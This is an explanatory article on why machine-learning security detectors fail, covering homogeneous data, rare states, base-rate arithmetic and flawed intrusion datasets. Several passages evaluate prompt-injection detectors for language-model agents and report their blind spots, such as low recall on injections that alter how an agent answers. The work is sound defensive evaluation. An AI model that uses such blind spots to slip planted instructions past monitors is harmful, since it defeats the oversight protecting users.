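# How machine-learning security detectors fail on homogeneous training data and in rare states, and how to test for it

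## How a learned detector works and three ways it fails

In computer security, a detector is a system that labels an event, a file or a message as malicious or benign. Some detectors apply rules that a person wrote, while learned detectors get their criteria from examples. Engineers collect past cases, label each one as an attack or harmless, and run an algorithm that works out how to tell the two apart. Learned detectors filter spam, look for malware on laptops and phones, watch network traffic for intruders and, more recently, screen the text that goes into language models. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that security teams had by then used machine learning for several core tasks for nearly 20 years. *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Apruzzese,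 Laskov and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which over 90% of companies already had some machine learning in their defensive tools.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined detectors that learn a profile of normal network activity and flag departures from it. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the problems where machine learning does well. In January 2021, another CSET paper, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), warned that flaws in how models draw inferences from data can make even highly robust systems "fail catastrophically in the face of unforeseen circumstances". The paper is about states hacking one another and deliberately explores a worst case, so the phrase is a warning rather than a measurement. It also doesn't say what makes a circumstance unforeseen. For someone evaluating a detector, there are at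 least three answers. The training data may have come from too few places. Attackers may work in situations that the data barely covers. And a learned detector succeeds at some rate, whereas a written rule gives a fixed outcome, so no one will have been able to predict where some of the detector's failures occur.

### From labelled files to an alarm

The malware detector that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built and documented in *EMBER2024* illustrates the steps. To get labelled data, they spent 64 weeks gathering files that had just been submitted for the first time to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products. Antivirus products catch up with new malware over time, so the team used scans made at least 30 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest.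 This procedure is sensible, but it means that the labels are the antivirus products' later verdicts, and that the most ambiguous files appear in neither the training data nor the test data.

Next, a program turned each file into 2,568 numbers, called features, which are the only information the detector gets about the file. They include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, matches for 76 text patterns, and details of any digital signature. For files that are not Windows programs, only the first 696 features can be nonzero, and the rest are always zero.

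In the third step, training, Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The algorithm measures error with a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label, and builds the trees to reduce the average loss over all 2,626,000 training files. After 500 rounds, the result is a function that computes a score from the features.

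The detector raises an alarm when a file's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious files but also flags more harmless ones. To measure this tradeoff, engineers run the detector on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Here the test set held 606,000 files from the 12 weeks after the training year, half of them malicious. At the threshold where the detector flagged 1% of the harmless files, it flagged 94.48% of the malicious ones and missed about 16,700.

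### Rules and anomaly detectors

A rule is a condition written by a person that always gives the same verdict on the same match, and a signature is a rule for a known attack. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when one account fails 20 logins within a minute. It would miss an attacker who stops at 19 and anyone who logs in with a stolen password. Rules often miss attacks, especially new ones that have no signature yet. But anyone can find the login rule's gaps in advance by reading it, which nobody can do with 500 decision trees of up to 64 leaves each.

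Anomaly detectors train only on normal activity and flag whatever looks out of place, so they need no examples of attacks. Musser and Garriott explain that a detector with well-labelled data on past attacks can match new traffic to a known profile, while one without such data can still flag unusual traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that most of the machine learning in companies' defensive tools needs few or no labels, and that this kind is used mainly for anomaly detection. Because anomaly detectors look for unusual activity, which is not the same as malicious activity, they flag a harmless but unusual login and miss an attacker who behaves like an ordinary employee.

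### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a learned detector on its login system, which handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 100 of them attacks. The detector catches 99 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign sessions, causing about 1,000 false alarms a day.

| Measure | What it divides | Login example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | attacks flagged / all attacks | 99 / 100 = 99% |
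| Miss rate | attacks missed / all attacks | 1 / 100 = 1% |
| False-positive rate | benign sessions flagged / all benign sessions | 1,000 / 999,900 = 0.1% |
| Precision | attacks flagged / all sessions flagged | 99 / 1,099 = 9% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts / all sessions | 998,999 / 1,000,000 = 99.9% |

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the example, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but 91% of alarms are false because benign sessions outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one.

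Accuracy is the least useful figure in the table. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that is 90% benign, where a classifier can be right 90% of the time without detecting any attacks. The paper therefore averages the success rates on benign and attack traffic. The login data is far more lopsided, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99% on it, higher than the working detector's.

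All these measures depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, instead summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign event. AUC is useful when the test data differs from the training data. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues for AUC on the grounds that a result at a single threshold reflects both the choice of threshold and the quality of the model. But AUC can easily mislead, since it also counts performance at thresholds no one would use.

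Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, mixed with the benign files from the ordinary test set. AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. (For the ordinary test, their text gives 0.9949 and their table 0.9969.) The lower figure still looks respectable, but it means that the chance of a benign file outscoring a malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, about fifteen times as high. The area under the precision-recall curve fell further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Some of that drop is an artefact, because precision falls whenever malicious files become a smaller share of the mix, and here they went from half to about 2%. That change in the mix does not affect AUC.

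### Why training neglects rare states

A state is a combination of circumstances in which an event occurs, such as the protocol, device type, language and time of day. A rare state is one with few or no training examples. For instance, the company in the login example might still run an old remote-access gateway that carries 200 of the 1,000,000 daily sessions (0.02%) and 1 of the 100 attacks. If the one attack the detector misses each day is the one through the gateway, it misses every attack there and catches all the others.

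Training on days like this does little to fix the problem. Average loss over a sample is the sum, over all states, of each state's share of the sample times the average loss within it, and the gateway's share is 0.0002. Getting every gateway session wrong would add only 0.02 percentage points to the detector's error rate. If every error counts the same, a change to the model that caught the gateway attack but added two false alarms among the other 999,800 sessions would make the average worse, so training would rule it out.

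Engineers often give attacks extra weight to correct for this. Even if the weights make attacks and benign sessions count equally in total, the gateway attack would still make up only half a percent of what the algorithm minimises. Reweighting by label raises the weight of all attacks together, so a state that is rare among attacks keeps the same small share of their total weight.

The best-known demonstration comes from outside security. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The standard model correctly classified 97.3% of test images overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On a larger set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to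 identify hair colour, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

The type of failure depended on how much freedom the model had. Large models with ordinary settings got practically every training image right, including those in the worst group, but failed on new images from that group. They had fitted the few examples without learning anything that generalised. When Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on complexity, the bird model could no longer fit everything, and it classified 97.6% of training images correctly on average but only 35.7% in the worst group. This is the trade-off from the login example, in a real model. Keeping the penalty but minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss largely fixed the problem, and accuracy for that group reached 84.6% on the bird test. This method required knowing the groups beforehand. On a language task, the same penalty did not help,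 but stopping training early did.

Security data shows a similar pattern, though less cleanly. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compares several ways of combining models on CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of network traffic recorded over five days. The best single model had an accuracy of 99.5% and an average recall of 75.2% on the rare attack classes, those under 5% of the traffic. A majority vote among models had the same accuracy, but its rare-class recall was 58.9%, more than 16 points lower. The models had to name each attack as well as detect it, so some of the misses may be attacks given the wrong name rather than attacks classified as benign.

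File types in the EMBER2024 data are closer to true states. Linux programs make up 1% of the training files and Android apps 8%, against 59% for the most common Windows format. The detector trained on all file types had an AUC of 0.9981 on those Windows files, 0.9887 on Linux files and 0.9726 on Android files. Joyce and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each type. The Linux detector, trained on only 26,000 files, reached 0.9933 and so did better on Linux than the detector trained on those same files plus 2.6 million others. This would be expected if the larger detector had used most of its limited number of trees on Windows files. Rarity cannot fully explain the differences, though, because the larger detector did better on Linux files than on Android files, which were more common.

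A shortage of examples may not explain every missed attack. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) reports on a detector for Modbus TCP, a protocol that industrial controllers use to communicate. Recall was above 94% on six types of attack, but only 7.9% on replay attacks and 3.3% on attacks that manipulate the length of a message. In a replay attack, the intruder records a genuine message and sends it again, so the message itself may contain nothing for a detector to find. If so, more examples wouldn't help. Scarcity is also a plausible cause, since the test contained just 179 replay samples and more than a million normal ones.

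Some evidence also suggests that scarcity is manageable. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a network detector whose training multiplies the loss on each class by the inverse of its frequency, so that rare attacks weigh as much as common ones. The detector found all nine test samples of one denial-of-service attack and 33 of the 36 samples labelled infiltration. The paper cautions that this does not prove class scarcity solved. With only nine samples, a detector with a true recall of 75% would still find them all about once in thirteen tries. The method also works only on groups that somebody has named, such as the attack types in a benchmark, so it would not help with an old gateway that nobody has thought to label.

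### When the attacker picks the state

Recall is an average over states as well, and the weights in that average are not the defender's to set:

overall recall = sum over states of (share of attacks in the state × recall in the state)

In the login example, 99% of attacks arrive by ordinary routes, where recall is 100%, and 1% arrive through the gateway, where it is 0%. Overall recall is therefore 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%. Attackers can change the weights in this sum, 0.99 and 0.01, by choosing a different route. If half of the attacks move to the gateway, overall recall falls to 50%, and if all of them do, it falls to 0%. In both cases, the detector behaves in each state exactly as it did in the test, and its false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

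Because the formula's sum is linear in the shares, overall recall is lowest when every attack occurs in the state with the lowest recall. Sagawa and colleagues use the same reasoning to reduce the worst mixture of groups to the single worst group. If an attacker can choose the state freely, the detector's recall against that attacker is its recall in its worst state, regardless of its average recall.

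Attackers can't always choose freely, because they may lack the credentials for the gateway or not know that it exists. They can still look for it by trial and error, which works better against concentrated misses than against scattered ones. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, that an attacker who tries 500 times against a detector with a 99% success rate has a more than 99% chance of getting through. If each try has an independent 1% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. That attacker would set off about 495 alarms and face the same odds the next day. In the login example, all the misses are at the gateway, so an attacker who finds it once can come back through it every time without setting off an alarm.

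### Three failure modes

Homogeneous training data consists of examples from so few sources, tools, periods or attack types that they resemble one another more than the cases the detector meets in use. A large dataset can still be narrow. EMBER2024 contains 6,787 known malware families, but 12 of them account for 34% of all the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Joyce and colleagues tested the detector on the benign files and 2,709 malicious test files from 75 families that had no training examples. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 for the ordinary test. As with the challenge set, part of the drop comes from the smaller share of malicious files. The researchers still interpret it as a clear loss on new families, and they think the detector copes well with new versions of old ones. Homogeneity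 can go unnoticed because a test set from the same narrow source is narrow too, so the detector can do well on both by using a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in that data but has no stable link with malice.

A rare state can exist in data that is otherwise varied. The company in the example could collect logins from forty countries and a dozen attack tools and still have only 200 gateway sessions a day. Unlike the kinds of cases that homogeneous data may lack entirely, rare-state cases are present in the data, but there are too few of them to noticeably affect training or the average test score.

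The remaining failure comes from the detector's statistical behaviour and would occur even with perfect data. A learned detector with a 1% miss rate in every state misses one attack in a hundred, and no one can predict which one. The detector's score also doesn't help much in telling dangerous misses from harmless ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested attacks on both live models and detectors for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions. Attacks that two production detectors missed took over the model 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks that they caught would have done so 37% to 46% of the time. Most of the injections would have failed with no detector in place, and the detectors were no better at stopping the ones that worked. Repairing a learned detector is also uncertain. An engineer can fix a gap in a rule by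 adding a condition but has to retrain a learned detector, and Hoffman notes that retraining against one kind of deception can leave a model more open to another.

These failures make each other worse. Suppose the company collected its training data during three months at headquarters, where nobody uses the gateway. That narrow collection makes gateway use a rare state. The detector must score every session, and it gives gateway sessions a low score, which looks the same whether the login is harmless or the detector lacks evidence. With recall at 99%, the team sees no reason to investigate. A rule that raises an alarm on any gateway login without a second authentication factor would have covered those sessions from the first day, whether there were 200 or 200,000. It would have missed every attacker who had stolen the second factor, but the team could have seen that limitation by reading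 the rule before turning it on.

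## Setting the error rates the detector must meet

Before testing a learned detector, a company has to decide which error rates it can accept. The decision depends on what counts as one event, how many events there are, how many alarms the staff can review, and how much damage a missed attack would do.

### Events, alarms and the people who review them

A false-positive rate means little unless its unit is clear, such as sessions or users. If every user logs in five times a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign sessions affects about 0.5% of users daily. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 released prompt-injection detectors on the output of tools that a language-model agent calls, such as a calendar search or a password change. One, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs. Because an agent usually needs several outputs to finish a task, stopping at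 any flagged output would have blocked 59.8% of harmless tasks.

The company also has to decide what counts as an attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Its security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alarms, has nine members, and its network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The share of alerts that were right therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. In the login example, an attack will mean any session opened by someone other than the account's owner.

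Suppose the company has five analysts working eight hours a day, and each alarm takes ten minutes to review. They can review 240 alarms a day. The detector raises 1,099, which would take 23 analysts. If the five work through alarms as they arrive, they will reach about 22 of the 99 flagged attacks, even though the detector's recall is 99%. A detector with a recall of 65% but a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise 165 alarms, and the analysts could review them all and find 65 attacks.

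Real teams seem to face a similar overload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells detection products and benefits from such figures. But Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, counted 15,060 alerts in one week on a real company network, all from six rules in one tool.

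Not everyone agrees that false positives are the main problem. Yang and colleagues report that the 18 SOC members Kokulu and colleagues interviewed worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts but, surprisingly, not about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) offer a likely explanation in *99% False Positives*. Practitioners attribute most false positives to benign triggers, which they regard as true alarms that they may choose to ignore. This relabeling does little to reduce the workload, because someone still has to look at a benign trigger the first time, although the team can then write an exception for it.

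Reviewers also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms in their own SOC. The analysts reached the right verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study covered one small team, and the 83% combines true and false alarms, so it can't serve as a miss rate. When an analyst dismisses a true alarm, the attack gets through, but it still counts as caught in the detector's recall.

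Suppose that reviewing an alarm costs $15 and a missed attack costs $5,000 on average. Using a stricter threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% removes about 900 false alarms a day and saves $13,500, the cost of 2.7 missed attacks. If the stricter threshold would miss three or more extra attacks a day, the company should keep the looser one and hire 18 more analysts. If it can't hire them, it must stay within the limit of 240 alarms. The $5,000 is an average, and an intruder with an administrator's account can do far more damage than one with a trainee's, which is a reason to set separate requirements for the two.

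### From error rates to precision

Precision follows from three numbers: the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of all sessions, a share *b* are attacks, and the detector flags *r* of those, so true alarms make up *rb* of all sessions. The remaining 1 − *b* are benign, and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *b*). Dividing true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule for this case:

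precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the login example, *b* is 0.0001, *r* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001. Precision is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999), the same 9% as before. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% at the same recall would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 50%. Perfect recall at the original false-positive rate would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

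The classic statement of this argument is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. He concluded that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limit how well intrusion detection works.

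The arithmetic is correct, but Axelsson had to assume both the number of intrusions and how many false alarms operators would tolerate. No one had studied that tolerance in computer security, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The team in Illinois has kept working with far worse precision, partly because software has handled some of its alerts automatically since 2020. Its records also suggest that false alarms are not the only limit, since 4 of the 11 successful attacks from the alert period could not be detected from network alerts at all.

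An evaluator can also solve the formula for the false-positive rate that a desired precision *p* requires:

*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For half the alarms in the login example to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.0099%. For nine in ten to be real, it must be 0.0011%, or 11 false alarms a day.

The formula also shows why precision measured in a vendor's test rarely carries over to real use. On a test set that is half attacks, the login detector would have a precision of 99.9%, because the base rate is 5,000 times as high as in real use. The company should ask the vendor for recall and the false-positive rate, then combine them with its own base rate to calculate precision.

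### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector's recall can fall sharply while its accuracy barely changes. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested an Android malware detector on two datasets, each with ten benign apps for every malicious one. Accuracy was 99.4% on the easier dataset and 98.0% on the harder one, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly inappropriate.

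Unlike accuracy, AUC is not biased towards the larger class, but it has a different weakness. Consider two invented detectors for the company's logins. Detector A scores 20 of the 100 attacks above every benign session, and each of the other 80 above 98% of benign sessions. Detector B scores 90 attacks above every benign session, but scores the other 10 like randomly chosen benign sessions. AUC is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.984 for A and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for B.

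| | AUC | Recall at 0.1% false positives (1,000 false alarms a day) | Recall at 2% false positives (20,000 false alarms a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.984 | 20% | 100% |
| Detector B | 0.950 | 90% | 90% |

Detector A has the higher AUC because it catches more attacks at every false-positive rate of 2% or more, but those rates produce more alarms than anyone could review. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detector B catches more than four times as many attacks as A.

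Real detectors can also rank differently by AUC than by recall at a low false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared several prompt-injection detectors. Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). At 0.1%, PromptGuard was ahead again, with 9.4% against 6.6%. A buyer therefore needs to choose a false-positive rate before comparing products. Liu found that giving one detector the user's request as extra input raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. The developer had not documented this way of using the detector, so adding the request may not be a bad idea in itself.

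Uetz and colleagues suggest dropping the fixed threshold and having analysts work down a ranked list until their time runs out. For the company, reviewing the 240 highest-scoring sessions would be the same as raising the threshold until only 240 alarms remain. Uetz and colleagues' best ranking method averaged an AUC of 0.92 on eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking by each rule's severity level. The ordering is better, but a team can't tell from the AUC alone how many attacks it would find in the first 240 sessions. Arp and colleagues recommend computing AUC only up to a false-positive rate that staff can handle, and stating how much work the false alarms would cause.

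Jacob and colleagues found the threshold for a target rate by scoring labelled examples, calculating recall and the false-positive rate at many thresholds, and interpolating between them. They used their test data for this and wrote that they should have used separate data. A company can only use past sessions to choose a threshold, so tuning it on the test set makes the result look better than it will be in use.

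### What released detectors achieve

Jacob and colleagues recently reported both error rates for a prompt-injection detector that they trained from a language model with 8 billion parameters. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%, even though its AUC was 0.998. Because recall can drop this way, the earlier calculation was optimistic in assuming that the login detector would keep its 99% recall with a tenth of the false alarms.

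Developers' own figures can be much higher than independent ones. Meta reported that PromptGuard had a recall of 71% at 1% false positives, but Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. Liu measured a recall of 69.4% at the same false-positive rate for its successor, Prompt Guard 2, on one agent benchmark. The best detector on that benchmark, from Horizon-Labs, had a recall of 82.2% there, 100% on a second benchmark and 37.7% on a third. If injections were as rare as attacks in the login example, a detector with a recall of 82.2% at 1% false positives would have a precision of only 0.8%. Liu treats his recall figures as upper bounds because nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors. He did not test commercial detectors available only through a vendor's interface.

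Large general-purpose models have not removed the trade-off. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports on models that look for injections in web pages. Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.77% to 4.84% depending on how the page was presented. A 0.8-billion-parameter detector trained for the task had false-positive rates from 1.35% to 7.40%. On the company's million logins, even a 1.35% rate would produce about 13,500 false alarms a day.

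False positives also concentrate in particular states. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts that contain security vocabulary, such as a programmer's question about attacks. Among settings with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test, even the best flagged about 23% of these harmless prompts. A detector with a low average false-positive rate can therefore still interrupt some users often.

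### What a miss rate means under repeated attempts

An attacker has good odds against a 1% miss rate with far fewer than the 500 attempts in Krasser's calculation. If attempts are independent, 69 of them give a 50% chance of getting through at least once, and 100 give a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100). To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the company would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

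Independence is a strong assumption, because most detectors compute the same score every time they receive the same input, so if they miss an attempt, they will also miss an exact copy. Suppose one attack method in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a method at random and uses it for all 100 attempts has a 1% chance of getting in, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. If the method works, though, all 100 attempts succeed. The average is one miss per 100 attempts in both cases, so overall recall is the same whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in a blind spot.

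Liu's results look much more like blind spots. He used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge and set its threshold to allow 1% false positives. It caught 69% and 61% of the attacks in two groups that used computer code, but only 1% of those that tried to change how the agent answered the user's own question. An attacker with that last aim would rarely need a second attempt to evade it. Liu's prompt was about unwanted actions, so a different question might close this gap, but it might also cause more false alarms.

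Alarms on failed attempts work in the defender's favour. Suppose that each alarm gives the staff a probability *q* of shutting the attacker out for good. With a miss rate of *m* and independent attempts, the chance that the attacker ever gets in is:

*m* / (1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*))

If the detector misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely has a 9% chance of succeeding before being stopped when staff act on one alarm in ten, and a 3% chance when they act on one in three. Reducing false alarms can therefore help against a persistent attacker even if recall stays the same, because staff can act on more of the true alarms.

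The benefit disappears if the attacker can come back with a new account and address, or can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an openly released detector and search for its blind spots without setting off an alarm. Staff who see thousands of failed attempts every day may also have little reason to respond to one. In November 2021, an attacker tried several servers at the Illinois centre without success, found a misconfigured database at 3:42 the next morning, and was downloading files to the server two minutes later.

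### A specification for the login detector

Suppose that 2,000 of the company's daily sessions use administrator accounts, none of them through the old gateway, and that two of the 100 attacks are among these. With room for 240 alarms a day, the company could allow 100 false ones and divide them as follows:

| State | Benign sessions a day | Highest false-positive rate | False alarms a day | Lowest recall |
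|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logins | 997,703 | 0.007% | 70 | 90% |
| Administrator accounts | 1,998 | 1% | 20 | 99% |
| Old gateway | 199 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Small states can afford a much higher false-positive rate. Flagging 5% of benign gateway sessions costs ten alarms a day, while the same rate among ordinary logins would cost 50,000. Engineers can therefore set a lower threshold for the gateway and catch more attacks there. The rest of the specification fixes how the company will apply these numbers:

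- The detector judges each session once, before the user can open any data.
- Engineers choose a threshold for each state using the company's own past sessions, and use those sessions for neither training nor the final test.
- Analysts review every alarm within an hour and lock the account if they confirm an attack.
- The detector fails if it misses any figure in the table, whatever its overall recall.

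With one gateway attack a day, testers will have to stage attacks to check the 95% floor in a reasonable time. If the detector passes, attackers cannot push its recall below 90% by moving between the three states, as long as they use the same methods within each state as the testers did.

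## Checking whether the training data is too uniform

The recall figures in the login specification hold only if attackers use the same methods as the testers. Before running any test, an evaluator should therefore check how varied the examples are.

A dataset can be uniform in several ways at once. All the traffic may come from one test network, or all the attacks from one tool run with the same settings every time. The malware may come from a single app store or from only a few months. Many examples may be near-duplicates, such as copies of one program with a few bytes changed.

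Another problem arises when the source of an example predicts its label. If all attacks came from one place and all benign examples from another, anything that distinguishes the two places also separates attacks from benign activity. The Android detector whose recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% is an example. Arp and colleagues took their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of randomly chosen apps came from Google Play, while about 70% of apps that at least ten antivirus products flagged came from Chinese app stores. A researcher who collects benign and malicious apps without checking their origin will therefore tend to get them from different stores.

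The team's easier dataset combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores. The harder one kept the same benign apps but took its malware from Google Play too. On the harder dataset, the recall of a second detector, Opseqs, fell from 88.3% to 73.4%, a larger drop than the first detector's, and its precision fell from 82.2% to 71.3%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, which is hard to explain unless the detectors had learned to recognise stores. The drop alone doesn't prove this, since malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to spot.

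### Why more of the same does not help

Suppose the login company hires a tester who runs one attack tool in three configurations, 500 times each. Attacks from the same configuration are so alike that the detector nearly always catches both of any pair or misses both. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ. For *k* groups of *m* examples each, the number of independent examples that would measure recall equally well is:

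effective number = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With three groups of 500 and a correlation of 0.9, the 1,500 attacks count as about 3.3 independent ones. Recording ten times as many attacks with the same three configurations still gives 3.3, because the result can never exceed *k*/ρ, the number of groups divided by the correlation. Adding 500 attacks in a fourth configuration raises it to 4.4. Even 4.4 is probably an overestimate, because the formula assumes that the configurations are a random sample of those attackers use, and a tester's preferred configurations are unlikely to be a random sample.

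Extra copies can also harm training. If the company has 500 other attacks, the staged ones make up 75% of the total. Ten times as many staged attacks would make up 97%, and the other attacks would have even less influence on the average loss.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a revision of a paper presented in 2022, reports the Android experiment alongside a review of 30 papers on machine learning in security. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of mistake, and a third helped settle disagreements.

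| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where it was fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data does not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not exist in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model uses artefacts that have nothing to do with security | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | The final settings depend on the test data | 10% |
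| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the model with simpler methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures ignore the needs of the application | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The model gets no realistic test, and the paper doesn't discuss the limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |

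Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%, counting partial cases. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances in their text. The figure for spurious correlations is probably too low, because reviewers couldn't judge papers that didn't try to explain their model's decisions. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. Of those 49, 69% agreed that sampling bias is frequent in security papers.

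Two of the team's other experiments show the effects of such artefacts. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, relied on combinations of brackets, commas and buffer sizes. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, a simple linear model with about one-eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities, while VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The other experiment tested models that identify a program's author. Many of the programmers in the dataset had pasted the same personal template into every file, including code they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, the models learned more useful signals, and accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level.

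The review covers research from the decade before it first appeared, so its percentages may not apply to current work. A later review suggests the problem may persist, at least in network security. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 papers published from 2015 to 2023 that used public datasets for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). It found that questionable assumptions about the data were common and that researchers rarely looked at the raw traffic.

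### Faults in public intrusion datasets

The best-documented case is CICIDS2017, the five-day benchmark on which a majority vote among models did so badly on rare attacks. It contains more than 2.8 million flows, each of which is meant to summarise one network connection. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the original recordings and to the software that had turned them into flows. They found errors at nearly every stage:

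- The software treated a connection as finished when one side signalled that it had no more to send, although the other side still had to do the same. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.
- The dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time, without checking their content. Many failed or empty connections therefore count as attacks.
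- One denial-of-service tool, Hulk, should have kept connections to the web server open. The version in the dataset asked the server to close them, so the attack didn't work.
- The published files include addresses and timestamps, which a model can use as shortcuts.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic, and models then achieved the highest scores anyone had reported on this data. The corrections improved the labels but couldn't add variety to the attacks, because the team worked from the same recordings. They did not know whether the attack tools had run with fixed or varying settings, and warned that a detector trained on one configuration might fail on another.

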